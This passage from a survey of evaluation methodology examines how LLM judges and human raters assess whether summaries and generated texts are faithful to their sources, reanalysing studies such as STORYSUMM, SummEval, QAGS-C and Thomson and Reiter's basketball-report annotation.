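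Models also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and asked five judges to compare them with the originals. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. One of the paper's summaries wrongly says that all five judges preferred shorter answers. Soumik counts a tie as the correct verdict, although an answer almost three times as long may well contain something useful that the original lacks.

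### The same content in a different style

Formatting makes a cleaner test because it can change without affecting the content. Soumik's judges compared answers in plain prose with versions in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullets and bold type. On the same scale, where 0 means no preference, four of the five judges clearly preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored +0.10. Each score is an average over both orders in which the answers were shown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

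Soumik asked judges to choose the better answer, and a reader may reasonably find bullets helpful. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, instead asked which text was more faithful. The two texts were the same correct answer, with and without a bullet in front of it, so neither was more faithful. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favored the version with the bullet.

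| Judge | One or two words, English | One or two words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

A judge with no preference would be near 50%. But Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so Gemini's 0% could mean that it is biased against bullets or that it always picks the same position when the texts are equivalent. A constant preference for one position can't explain why DeepSeek's figure rises from 24% to 81%.

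These preferences mattered little when one answer was clearly wrong. Given a correct answer and one that contradicted the source, GLM-5.2 chose the correct one 99% of the time. Style probably matters more when two texts are almost equally faithful, which is common when a developer compares two good systems.

The 99% score was initially 84.5%. A setting in Ballı's software had cut many of the false answers down to a few words, and about 12% of them were identical to the correct answers. The judge still seemed weak in a larger sample, and Ballı found the fault only by reading the texts. A low score on pairs with machine-written errors can therefore result from faults in the pairs rather than in the judge.

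### Newer judges

The ContextualJudgeBench results cover o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, and other models about as old. Reasoning models did best, so current judges would probably score higher. GPT-4o's tendency to overrule an answer key was already largely gone in GPT-5.

Newer scores on the same benchmark don't resolve the question, because they come from small models used in a different way. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 373 of the pairs. It compared the total log-probability each model assigned to the two texts, rather than asking the model to choose. Most models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing and favoured shorter texts. The method encourages that preference, because every additional token lowers the total.

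The order of the answers and the choice of judge still mattered in other tests from late 2026. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one LLM judge changed its verdict on 22% of items when the order of the two answers changed. A reward model, which scores each text separately, did so on 0.2%. On a hallucination detection test, the LLM judge was right 72.8% of the time and a stronger hosted one 74.5%, compared with 58.1% for always giving the same answer.

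Soumik, by contrast, calls the order effect negligible in the five models tested, with scores of at most 0.04. But those pairs consisted of two identical texts. The judges of 2023 also handled identical texts correctly, always calling a tie, but changed their verdicts when the order of two similar texts was swapped.

A judge may also favour texts from its own model family. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examined answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Llama model, rating each answer separately. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as the judge, the measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in Llama's. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, or its additions may have been harder for it to detect. A small difference between the two models in the study's main comparison disappeared with the new judge.

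### The better text may still be unfaithful

As the amoxicillin example showed, the more faithful of two texts can still be unfaithful. A system's win rate also depends on its opponent. Suppose every text by system P contains one unsupported sentence. P would win every comparison with a system whose texts each contain two, and lose every comparison with a system that makes no errors, but P's share of faithful texts would be zero either way.

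ContextualJudgeBench allows pairs in which even the better text is unfaithful. In the summary group, the better text can have a faithfulness score as low as 0.75, provided the other text scores lower. If the score is the share of supported sentences, up to a quarter of the sentences in the "correct" summary may be unfaithful. A judge can therefore be marked correct for choosing a summary it should reject if asked about it alone.

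As one remedy, Xu and colleagues tried a prompt that required judges to answer yes or no on whether each text was faithful before choosing between them. This hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but the additional answers can distinguish a pair of faithful texts from a pair of unfaithful ones.

Franzone and colleagues built their own benchmark of legal answers. An LLM labelled each answer separately, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. Of the 3,600 comparisons, 2,380 were ties, where a judge required to choose A or B would still have named a winner.

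## Whether human raters can disregard style when judging support

Researchers test LLM judges against human labels, so a style that misleads both people and models can go unnoticed. Most studies rely on instructions to keep style from misleading raters. Duong and colleagues told their raters to consider only faithfulness, while the 2019 WikiBio workers had to weigh it together with naturalness and informativeness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how style affects the errors that crowd workers report, though only part of the study concerns faithfulness.

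### Which errors lower a quality score

Hosking and colleagues used three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a compelling product description from a specification, and explain how to do something. The 900 responses came from four language models and the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowd workers checked each response for ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

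Only one of the ten, "inconsistency", concerns a supplied source. It applies when the response misrepresents or changes information from the request. "Factuality" applies when the response is wrong about the world, regardless of the request, and workers were to check Wikipedia or Google. "Contradiction" means that the response contradicts itself. The other seven cover faults such as repetition, bad formatting and refusing a reasonable request.

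A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and inconsistency and factual errors lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no effect, though they were the rarest. Quality scores are therefore a poor substitute for faithfulness labels, but this result doesn't show that people judge support badly when asked about it directly.

A more worrying result comes from a second check, in which Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Workers still marked them as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although the instructions told them to judge each error separately. A bad general impression apparently affected their ratings of unrelated errors.

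Agreement between workers, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues call this good, but AC1 can be high by chance when errors are rare. Two people who each flagged 16% of texts at random would agree on 73% of them and get an AC1 of 0.63. An AC1 of 0.64 therefore can't rule out guessing, but the workers almost certainly weren't guessing, since they rated the mismatched response lower in over 97% of pairs.

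### Assertive and cautious answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set of responses had no such instruction. Crowd workers labelled 1,500 responses from five models, and the three researchers carefully labelled 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

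| Tone requested | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowd raters reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowd raters reported inconsistency at 58% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses but only 13% for assertive ones. Complexity had no such effect, with crowd raters reporting about a quarter as much inconsistency as the researchers for both simple and complex language.

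The effect on factual errors is better established than the effect on inconsistency. Judging from the percentages, the researchers labelled only 48 cautious and 57 assertive responses. Between the two tones, the gap between crowd and researchers grew by 17 points for factual errors (rough 95% interval 2 to 32) and by 11 points for inconsistency (−4 to 26), so chance could explain the increase for inconsistency. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each response.

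Two features of the set-up probably made the crowd look worse. Each label combines about four votes, and a tie counts as half an error. If each worker independently noticed a third of the errors, the combined labels would capture only 26% of them. Workers also typically took less than three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error, based on their pay of 60 pence per task and a median rate of over £13 an hour.

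### How far the result applies to faithfulness

The how-to requests contain only a question and no source, so a response can hardly misrepresent anything in them. The product requests include a source but also ask for persuasive writing. The inconsistency question covers contradictions better than unsupported additions. For example, a summary of the pneumonia patient's record might add that he went home after two days. This addition would arguably not misrepresent or change anything in the record, and no worker could check it on Wikipedia.

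Tone may also influence raters less when the evidence is on the screen, because they can check a claim against it instead of looking the claim up elsewhere or going by how it sounds. This is easy with a short table, but a long article takes more effort to read, so raters are again tempted to skip the check.

A text's confidence is part of its content as well as its style. If a doctor's letter says "probable pneumonia", a summary that says "he has pneumonia" overstates the letter's certainty. Raters should therefore flag more errors in assertive texts when the source is uncertain, which makes the crowd's tendency to flag fewer harder to excuse.

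A clean test would keep the source and the errors fixed, change only the tone or fluency, and ask people what the source supports. No such experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest is *Critical or Compliant?* by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025). They showed each of 800 crowd workers an image, a short scenario and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The researchers altered some of the reasoning to introduce an omission, contradiction or invented detail, and substituted words such as "might" or "definitely" to make the tone hedged or confident. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

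Workers in Park and colleagues' study reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures appear to include reasoning with no inserted error, because the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. Some of the fall could therefore be in false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions, which don't make a text unfaithful. The study gives good evidence that confident wording makes people less likely to object, but weaker evidence that it makes them miss unsupported statements. The workers had no training, and each judged a single example.

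### Asking only about support

Raters' answers depend on the question they are asked. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers who had just checked for errors gave quality scores that reflected the errors more closely than the scores of workers who hadn't.

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared joint and separate questions on 300 restaurant descriptions, each rated by three crowd workers. When workers rated naturalness, informativeness and quality together on a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54. When they rated each in a separate task, and did not see the source data when rating naturalness, that correlation fell to −0.01. But the correlation between naturalness and informativeness was already low, at 0.15, when workers rated them together, and was −0.18 when they rated them separately. Informativeness here means including all the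 useful information, so even this result is about coverage rather than faithfulness.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't always help them judge it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, with deliberate errors of fact or language in some of the answers. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Judges compared pairs of answers, and their choices gave each type of answer an Elo rating, as in chess. When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, short correct answers were rated 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which implies that the correct answer would win 51% of the time. When twenty better-educated annotators, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged accuracy, the ratings were 1040 and 787, which implies 81%.

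Even the experts seem to have let language affect their judgement of accuracy. They gave short answers with grammatical mistakes but no factual errors a rating of 898, the same as short answers with one minor factual error. These ratings are imprecise because the experts judged only 200 pairs across 12 types of answer. Bad grammar can also obscure what an answer means. The judges had no source to consult, so Wu and Aji show that a separate accuracy question isn't enough when raters don't check facts, but they don't show that it fails when raters have the evidence in front of them.

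Raters seem better able to disregard style when they have a source to check against. In the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Maynez and colleagues, they seem to have judged faithfulness largely separately from the quality of the writing. In some studies, raters still judge both together. For example, in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), the same three crowd workers rated each summary for informativeness, factuality and fluency.

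### Evidence, training and more raters

Requiring raters to point to the supporting passage should make them less likely to accept a claim because it sounds right, but this seems to be untested. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested the easier alternative of highlighting the evidence for raters. Experienced freelancers checked parts of long summaries, half of them with an inserted error. They were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with them, even when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. Agreement fell slightly with highlights, from a kappa of 0.71 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Most raters said they needed to read the whole document anyway.

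Judging a summary clause by clause did reduce disagreement between raters. On summaries of science fiction stories, the typical spread between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100. Part of the drop comes from averaging many yes/no answers, which smooths out individual mistakes. Raters who judge one clause at a time may also be less influenced by their general impression of the writing, but Krishna and colleagues didn't vary the style, so we can't tell this from their study.

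Evidence that training helps raters disregard style is mostly indirect. Wu and Aji's experts did better than crowd workers given the same instructions, but the two groups differed in education, not training. General screening is insufficient, since the crowd workers had each completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. A qualifying test would have to include fluent, confident texts with known errors. No study seems to have measured whether such a test makes raters less sensitive to tone.

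Adding raters reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. If each of five raters is independently right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But if a confident tone lowers each rater's chance of noticing an error to 40%, the majority notices it 32% of the time, less often than one rater alone. High agreement between the majority and an LLM judge can also hide shared mistakes. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the majority of five raters agreed with an LLM judge on whether a text was faithful in all 100 cases, but this doesn't show how often the raters agreed with one another or whether the same wording misled both the raters and the judge.

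### Raters trained to judge attribution

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers the strongest defence of human rating. Nine full-time annotators first read the text without its source and said whether they could understand it. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it supported all the information in the text. They were to ask whether they could truthfully put "according to the source" in front of the text. The instructions gave examples of qualities to ignore, such as relevance to the conversation.

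Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which annotators justified every rating in writing. The researchers reviewed the mistakes, revised the instructions and settled difficult cases. Five annotators then judged each text. Their agreement on support, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 on news summaries, 0.74 on table descriptions, and 0.76 and 0.79 on two sets of conversational answers. These values are high for this task, and the outputs came from very different systems.

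The annotators also rejected fluent writing when the source didn't support it. In one conversation dataset, people wrote chatty replies using a Wikipedia sentence, often adding their own opinions. The annotators found every one of these replies understandable but only 15.6% supported. They found 92.4% of replies supported when the writer was a model trained to keep to the source. Rashkin and colleagues report that annotators also accepted incoherent summaries and irrelevant replies when the source supported them, as instructed, but give no rate for this. Personal opinions like those in the chatty replies are also easier to spot than a wrong detail in a confident summary.

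It isn't clear which part of the procedure was responsible. An audit of the summary ratings found 67% correct in the first batch and 100% in the last four, but the first figure rests on about six judgements, so the increase is weak evidence of a large training effect. On tables, audited quality started at 100% and ended at 94%. Time probably mattered as well. By the end, annotators still spent about 264 seconds on a summary and 194 on a table description, answering two questions about one text. Hosking and colleagues' workers typically had less time to answer seven questions about each of two texts.

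The annotators agreed less with experts than with each other. Alpha between the annotators and two of the researchers was 0.61 on 50 news summaries and 0.54 on 50 conversational answers. Most disagreements came from vague wording, such as a source that says only "Adams" when the answer names John Adams, and the annotators tended to be more lenient than the researchers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that whole-summary labels are similarly lenient, since a summary with one bad sentence among several good ones can pass.

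## Human labels of summaries checked again

Raters can agree closely with one another and still miss many errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had people label the same 96 summaries in several ways and compared what each method found. Six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote the summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. The stories average 767 words, so raters could easily read them in full, but fiction often leaves its facts implicit. In one story, a man keeps thinking of his valentine that "her heart was mine", and the reader learns that he means it literally when he cuts out her heart and eats it.

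The choice of raters made a large difference. In a first trial, apparently on 33 of the summaries, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted 97% as faithful. Freelancers hired through Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers themselves accepted 45%. The main comparison used three methods on all 96 summaries:

- Three Upwork freelancers labelled each sentence and explained every "unfaithful" label. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
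- Three of the researchers labelled whole summaries, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other freelancers wrote whether they agreed with each one, then labelled the whole summary.

For the final labels, Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error from the first two methods and checked those from the third by hand. This left 60 unfaithful summaries. The published percentages imply these counts:

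| Method | Flagged | Unfaithful in the final labels | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summaries | 43 | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| Freelancers shown GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 10 | 15 |

The freelancers who labelled sentences had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, far above the usual values for this task, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Part of the 0.85 may come from a third option, "just commentary", which was probably easy to agree on. The three researchers found eight more, although all three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. The two zeros in the last column mean little, because the researchers never checked those methods for false alarms.

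Errors that every method caught were usually about main events or plain facts, such as a summary saying that a trade brought 15 silver coins when it brought three in the story. Some methods missed subtler errors. Only the researchers objected to a summary saying that the man with the knife "prepares a meal for her", when in the story he sets a single plate, for himself. Only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions noticed that a summary had merged two characters, a man who turns the protagonist down and his husband, who insults her. Twelve summaries were flagged by just one of the three methods, so a fourth method would probably have found more.

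GPT-4's suggestions also misled people. Its prompt required it to name a possible inconsistency even if there was none. In one case, the freelancers accepted its suggestion that a character was not the victim of a curse, since the curse was aimed at her father. But she says in the story that the curse condemned her to her way of life.

A small trial on 33 summaries gives more reason for caution. Without help, freelancers accepted all eight faithful summaries and 13 of the 25 unfaithful ones. When they first read a critique written by Claude, they accepted five of the eight faithful summaries and 16 of the 25 unfaithful ones, so their judgments were no better than guessing.

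### Do raters average?

In most benchmarks, raters give one label per summary instead of one per sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these labels follow the one-error rule. Suppose a summary of the pneumonia patient's record reads: "A 45-year-old man had a persistent cough. He had pneumonia. He took amoxicillin." The sentence labels are 1, 1 and 0. A strict rater would call the summary unfaithful, while a rater who judges by overall impression might accept it.

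One summary can't show which rule a rater follows, but a correlation over many can. Here are four summaries of three sentences each, with labels by a strict rater and by a lenient one who accepts any summary that is mostly right:

| Supported sentences | Minimum | Mean | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
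| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rater's labels have a correlation of 1.00 with the minimum and 0.77 with the mean. The lenient rater's labels have a correlation of 0.58 with the minimum and 0.89 with the mean. If real labels correlate more strongly with the mean than with the minimum, the raters were probably lenient.

The benchmarks have no human labels for single sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five LLM judges label each sentence. The table gives the correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the mean did better than the minimum.

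| Benchmark | Sentences per text | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm (reports, papers, meetings and news) | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (news summaries) | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The two benchmarks with unanimous results are poor evidence about raters. No rater labelled the HaluEval summaries. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 news articles with their reference summaries, treated every reference as faithful, and had ChatGPT write a plausible false version of each. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests. Zhang and colleagues describe this in an appendix but still count HaluEval as evidence about human labels. A likelier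 reason for the result is that some references include details or leftover web text that the article lacks. One such sentence lowers the minimum to 0, but the reference is still labelled "faithful" because all references were assumed to be.

The problem on AggreFact-Other is that the software used to split the texts into sentences produced many fragments. When Zhang and colleagues labelled 25 texts by hand, they set aside 54% of the pieces as fragments or unclear. After that, only about 4% of the texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and mean can differ only on mixed texts. Although one supported sentence is not a good reason to accept a whole text, taking the highest sentence label also did better than taking the lowest for all five judges, probably because they were rejecting fragments of acceptable answers.

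That leaves two benchmarks on which the judges split three to two, mostly by margins well within the uncertainty. Errors by the judges could also produce this pattern. False alarms distort the minimum more than the mean, so with a noisy judge even a strict rater's labels can follow the mean more closely. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this happens on AggreFact-CNN once a judge is wrong about more than 17.5% of sentences. They estimate error rates of 12% to 16% for the five judges, but from only 82 sentences. They write that every 95% confidence interval lies below 17.5%, but their table shows upper bounds of 22% to 26%.

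A strict rater who overlooks errors would also look lenient. Suppose the four summaries above are equally common, and a rater applies the one-error rule but notices each unsupported sentence only half the time. The expected correlations are 0.61 with the minimum and 0.64 with the mean. The test therefore doesn't show whether a rater forgave an error or missed it. Stricter instructions might help a rater who forgives errors, but they would do little for the *STORYSUMM* freelancers, who judged one sentence at a time and still missed errors in 25 summaries.

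### The sentences that all five judges flagged

Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong labels directly. They reviewed up to 25 texts per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" texts with a flagged sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
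| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Some of these are plain mistakes that raters should have caught. One summary says Barcelona are six points clear, when the article says their manager is six games from winning the title. But at least three of the five confirmed cases on DiverSumm are boilerplate such as "This report will be updated as events warrant." The source doesn't support that sentence, so it fails a strict test, but a rater may have ignored it because it isn't about the subject.

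The confirmation rates are high, but they apply to few texts. On AggreFact-CNN, the review covered nearly all the flagged texts, and the ten bad sentences amount to wrong labels on only about 1% of the texts marked faithful. The true share must be higher, because the review left out any error that even one judge missed. The reviewers were also among the paper's authors, and they were asked only about sentences the judges had flagged, so they knew which ones were suspect.

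Zhang and colleagues took 10,270 summary sentences that people had individually labelled and had a model split each into about five claims. For all five judges on both datasets, the mean of a judge's scores for the claims followed the human label more closely than the minimum did. Because the labels come from people, this result is better evidence than HaluEval's. But when Zhang and colleagues checked 20 sentences in which all five judges had rejected a claim, they confirmed only nine errors. The judges seem to have been noisy here, which favours the mean over the minimum.

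### How the old labels became yes or no

The third re-examination used two older sets of labels, QAGS-C and SummEval, in the yes/no form that *TRUE* gave them. The QAGS-C labels come from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) and cover 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence. The original score was the share of sentences that a majority accepted, so a summary with one rejected sentence out of three got 0.67. *TRUE* counted a summary as faithful only if a majority accepted every sentence, so it labeled that summary unfaithful.

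With a majority vote on each sentence, a summary can count as faithful even though every worker found an unfaithful sentence in it. This happens if each of three workers rejects a different sentence of a three-sentence summary, because the other two workers accept that sentence. Workers were also told to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some "unfaithful" labels may record bad grammar. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51.

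*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had three experts and five crowd workers rate 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on consistency with the source and on three other qualities. *TRUE* ignores the crowd workers' ratings and counts a summary as faithful only if every expert gave it a 5 for consistency. A lower score from one expert is therefore enough to label a summary unfaithful, unlike in QAGS-C, where one doubtful worker doesn't change the label.

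The experts' alpha over all four qualities was 0.41 after the first round. They then looked at each other's scores and re-examined those that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may reflect deference to one another, though Fabbri and colleagues asked the experts to stay critical. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. In one example, the crowd workers gave low marks for consistency to a summary that was correct but repeated words.

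### Two models against the old labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the same summaries. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found, or answered "none". If a model quoted any words, the summary counted as unfaithful according to that model. Both models agreed with the old label on 83% of summaries in QAGS-C and 85% in SummEval. Two adjudicators then reviewed all 41 remaining cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 from SummEval.

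The most interesting cases are those in which both models opposed the label. The published percentages give these counts for how often the adjudicators sided with the models:

| Both models said | Old label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total | | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The models did best when they reported an error. When the old raters had marked an error and the models saw none, the adjudicators upheld the old label in 13 of 40 cases. Part of the difference may be real, since people do overlook errors, but a specific objection is also easier to confirm than a general claim that a summary is fine. The adjudicators also saw the models' reasons and quotations, while the old labels came with no explanation. The *STORYSUMM* freelancers, who were shown GPT-4's suggestions in a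 similar way, accepted a number of false ones.

The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, with no background in research on hallucination, and each used his own definition of it. They initially disagreed on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval ones. If discussion didn't settle a case, it went to a majority vote, with one vote each for the old label, the two models and the two adjudicators. So if both models disagreed with the old label and the adjudicators were still split, the label was overturned 3–2. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

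They conclude that models can catch errors that panels of experts overlook. That may be true for SummEval, but they wrongly describe the QAGS-C raters as experts too.

An earlier check in *TRUE* also found many wrong labels, though at lower rates. The label was wrong in 35 of 80 cases where the three best metrics all disagreed with it, and in 27 of 100 where one or two did. *TRUE* also checked 100 random cases, which Atasoy and colleagues did not, and found ten wrong labels. It covers several kinds of text, so the 10% isn't specific to summaries. Looking for cases where all the metrics disagree with the label is therefore a good way to find mistakes, but the error rate in those cases is a poor guide to the rate in the whole benchmark.

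Atasoy and colleagues recalculated the models' accuracy after replacing the old labels with the adjudicators'. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini from 87.7% to 96.2%. The procedure favours such gains because nobody rechecked a summary when both models and the old raters had missed the same error in it. In those cases, both models' answers are still counted as correct.

A further problem with the SummEval results is that the scores Atasoy and colleagues report don't match their own counts. They assumed that the 142 unchecked cases would turn out like the first 100, which may not be a random sample, and they report that GPT-5 Mini rose from 88.7% to about 91.0% and Gemini from 86.9% to about 90.7%, which keeps GPT-5 Mini ahead. But changing only the 100 checked labels gives about 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 91.4% for Gemini, and extending the same rates to all 242 gives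 about 94% and 97%, so Gemini comes out ahead either way. The same calculation reproduces the published QAGS-C results exactly.

### What wrong labels do to a ranking

Random mistakes in the labels narrow the gaps between checkers' scores but change their ranking only by chance. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a checker with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%.

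Raters' mistakes can reverse the ranking of two checkers if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries are faithful and 40 are not, and the raters overlook subtle errors in 20 of the 40. Checker P rejects all 40 unfaithful summaries and, wrongly, five faithful ones. Checker Q rejects only the 20 that the raters also rejected. P judges 95 summaries correctly and Q judges 80, but Q scores higher against the raters' labels because it agrees with them on all 100 summaries, while P agrees on 75.

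| Checker | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 75% |
| Q | 80% | 100% |

Every subtle error that P catches counts against it. Lenient labels would also favor metrics that average over sentences, such as SummaC and AlignScore, because averaging lets a false sentence through.

The change in ranking on SummEval may be an example of this, but it is hard to say which ranking is right. Gemini flagged more summaries than GPT-5 Mini, and the adjudicators also tended to flag summaries, calling 73 of the 100 they checked unfaithful. The new labels favour Gemini unfairly if the adjudicators were too easily persuaded, while the old labels favoured GPT-5 Mini if the original raters overlooked errors.

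On the *STORYSUMM* summaries, the choice of labels affects how close the best automatic method seems to come to human accuracy. This method, from an earlier study called FABLES, has ChatGPT split a summary into claims and GPT-4 check each one. Measured against the freelancers' sentence labels, its balanced accuracy was 67% and the researchers' was 69%, so it looks nearly as good as an expert. Measured against the final labels, it scored 65% and the researchers 86%. That 21-point gap overstates the researchers' advantage, because the final labels include every error they reported. A fair comparison would need labels from people who worked on neither set.

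The order of the weaker methods also changed. On the 63 summaries by newer models, a simple yes/no prompt to GPT-4 scored 59% against AlignScore's 50% when judged by the freelancers' labels, but 53% against 55% when judged by the final ones. With so few summaries, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The methods differed far more in the share of summaries they accepted as faithful. Of all 96 summaries, MiniCheck accepted 18%, and the language model Mixtral, prompted to reason before answering, accepted 97%. By the final labels, 37.5% were faithful.

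## Marking the exact errors: LLMs and crowd workers on descriptions of data

Annotators can mark the exact words that are wrong instead of labelling a whole text, which makes it possible to check each objection. Maynez and colleagues' raters did this for XSum. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a detailed procedure for marking errors in longer texts. They tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had written from game statistics.

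### Marking errors in a basketball report

Annotators mark each error, choose its type and write a correction. These are some of the marks on a sample report about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, which Thomson and Reiter assembled from fragments of real output:

| Marked words | Type | Correction or reason |
|---|---|---|
| "2", in the Suns' record of 3–2 | Number | 0 |
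| "Monday" | Name | Wednesday |
| "leading", said of the Grizzlies' Marc Gasol | Word | Mike Conley led the team, with 24 points |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" | Context | Implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he was a Sun |
| "averaging 19 points" so far this season | Not checkable | Sources give figures per game and per season, not up to a given date |

A sixth type, "other", is a last resort.

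Annotators mark untrue statements regardless of what data the system received, so the procedure measures factuality rather than faithfulness. The sample report says the Suns will next play in Boston, although the system had no information about the next game. If that had happened to be true, it wouldn't have counted as an error. Thomson and Reiter think factuality is closer to what readers want. It is also easier to check for annotators who know basketball, because they can use any website and don't have to look for each true statement in the data. A study of faithfulness could use the same procedure, but annotators would also have to mark true statements that the data doesn't support.

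It can be unclear how many errors a sentence contains. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds. "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" then has either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators are told to choose the reading with the fewest errors, here the wrong name. This rule doesn't settle cases where two readings have equally few errors. For example, "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if one changes either the player or the team.

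Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk and screened them with a report whose errors were already known. Workers had to find at least 70% of the errors to pass. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed annotated all 21 reports and were paid about $20 an hour.

The researchers then evened out trivial differences between the three sets of marks, such as "Boston Celtics" against "the Boston Celtics", corrected marks that broke the guidelines, and merged the sets by majority. This left 418 errors, about 20 per report. All three annotators had marked 301 of them, and only two had marked each of the other 117. Thomson and Reiter thought the third annotator had usually overlooked the error. If each annotator noticed errors independently and at the same rate, these counts would mean that each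 noticed about 89% of the errors and that the majority vote missed about 4%. The true share missed is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

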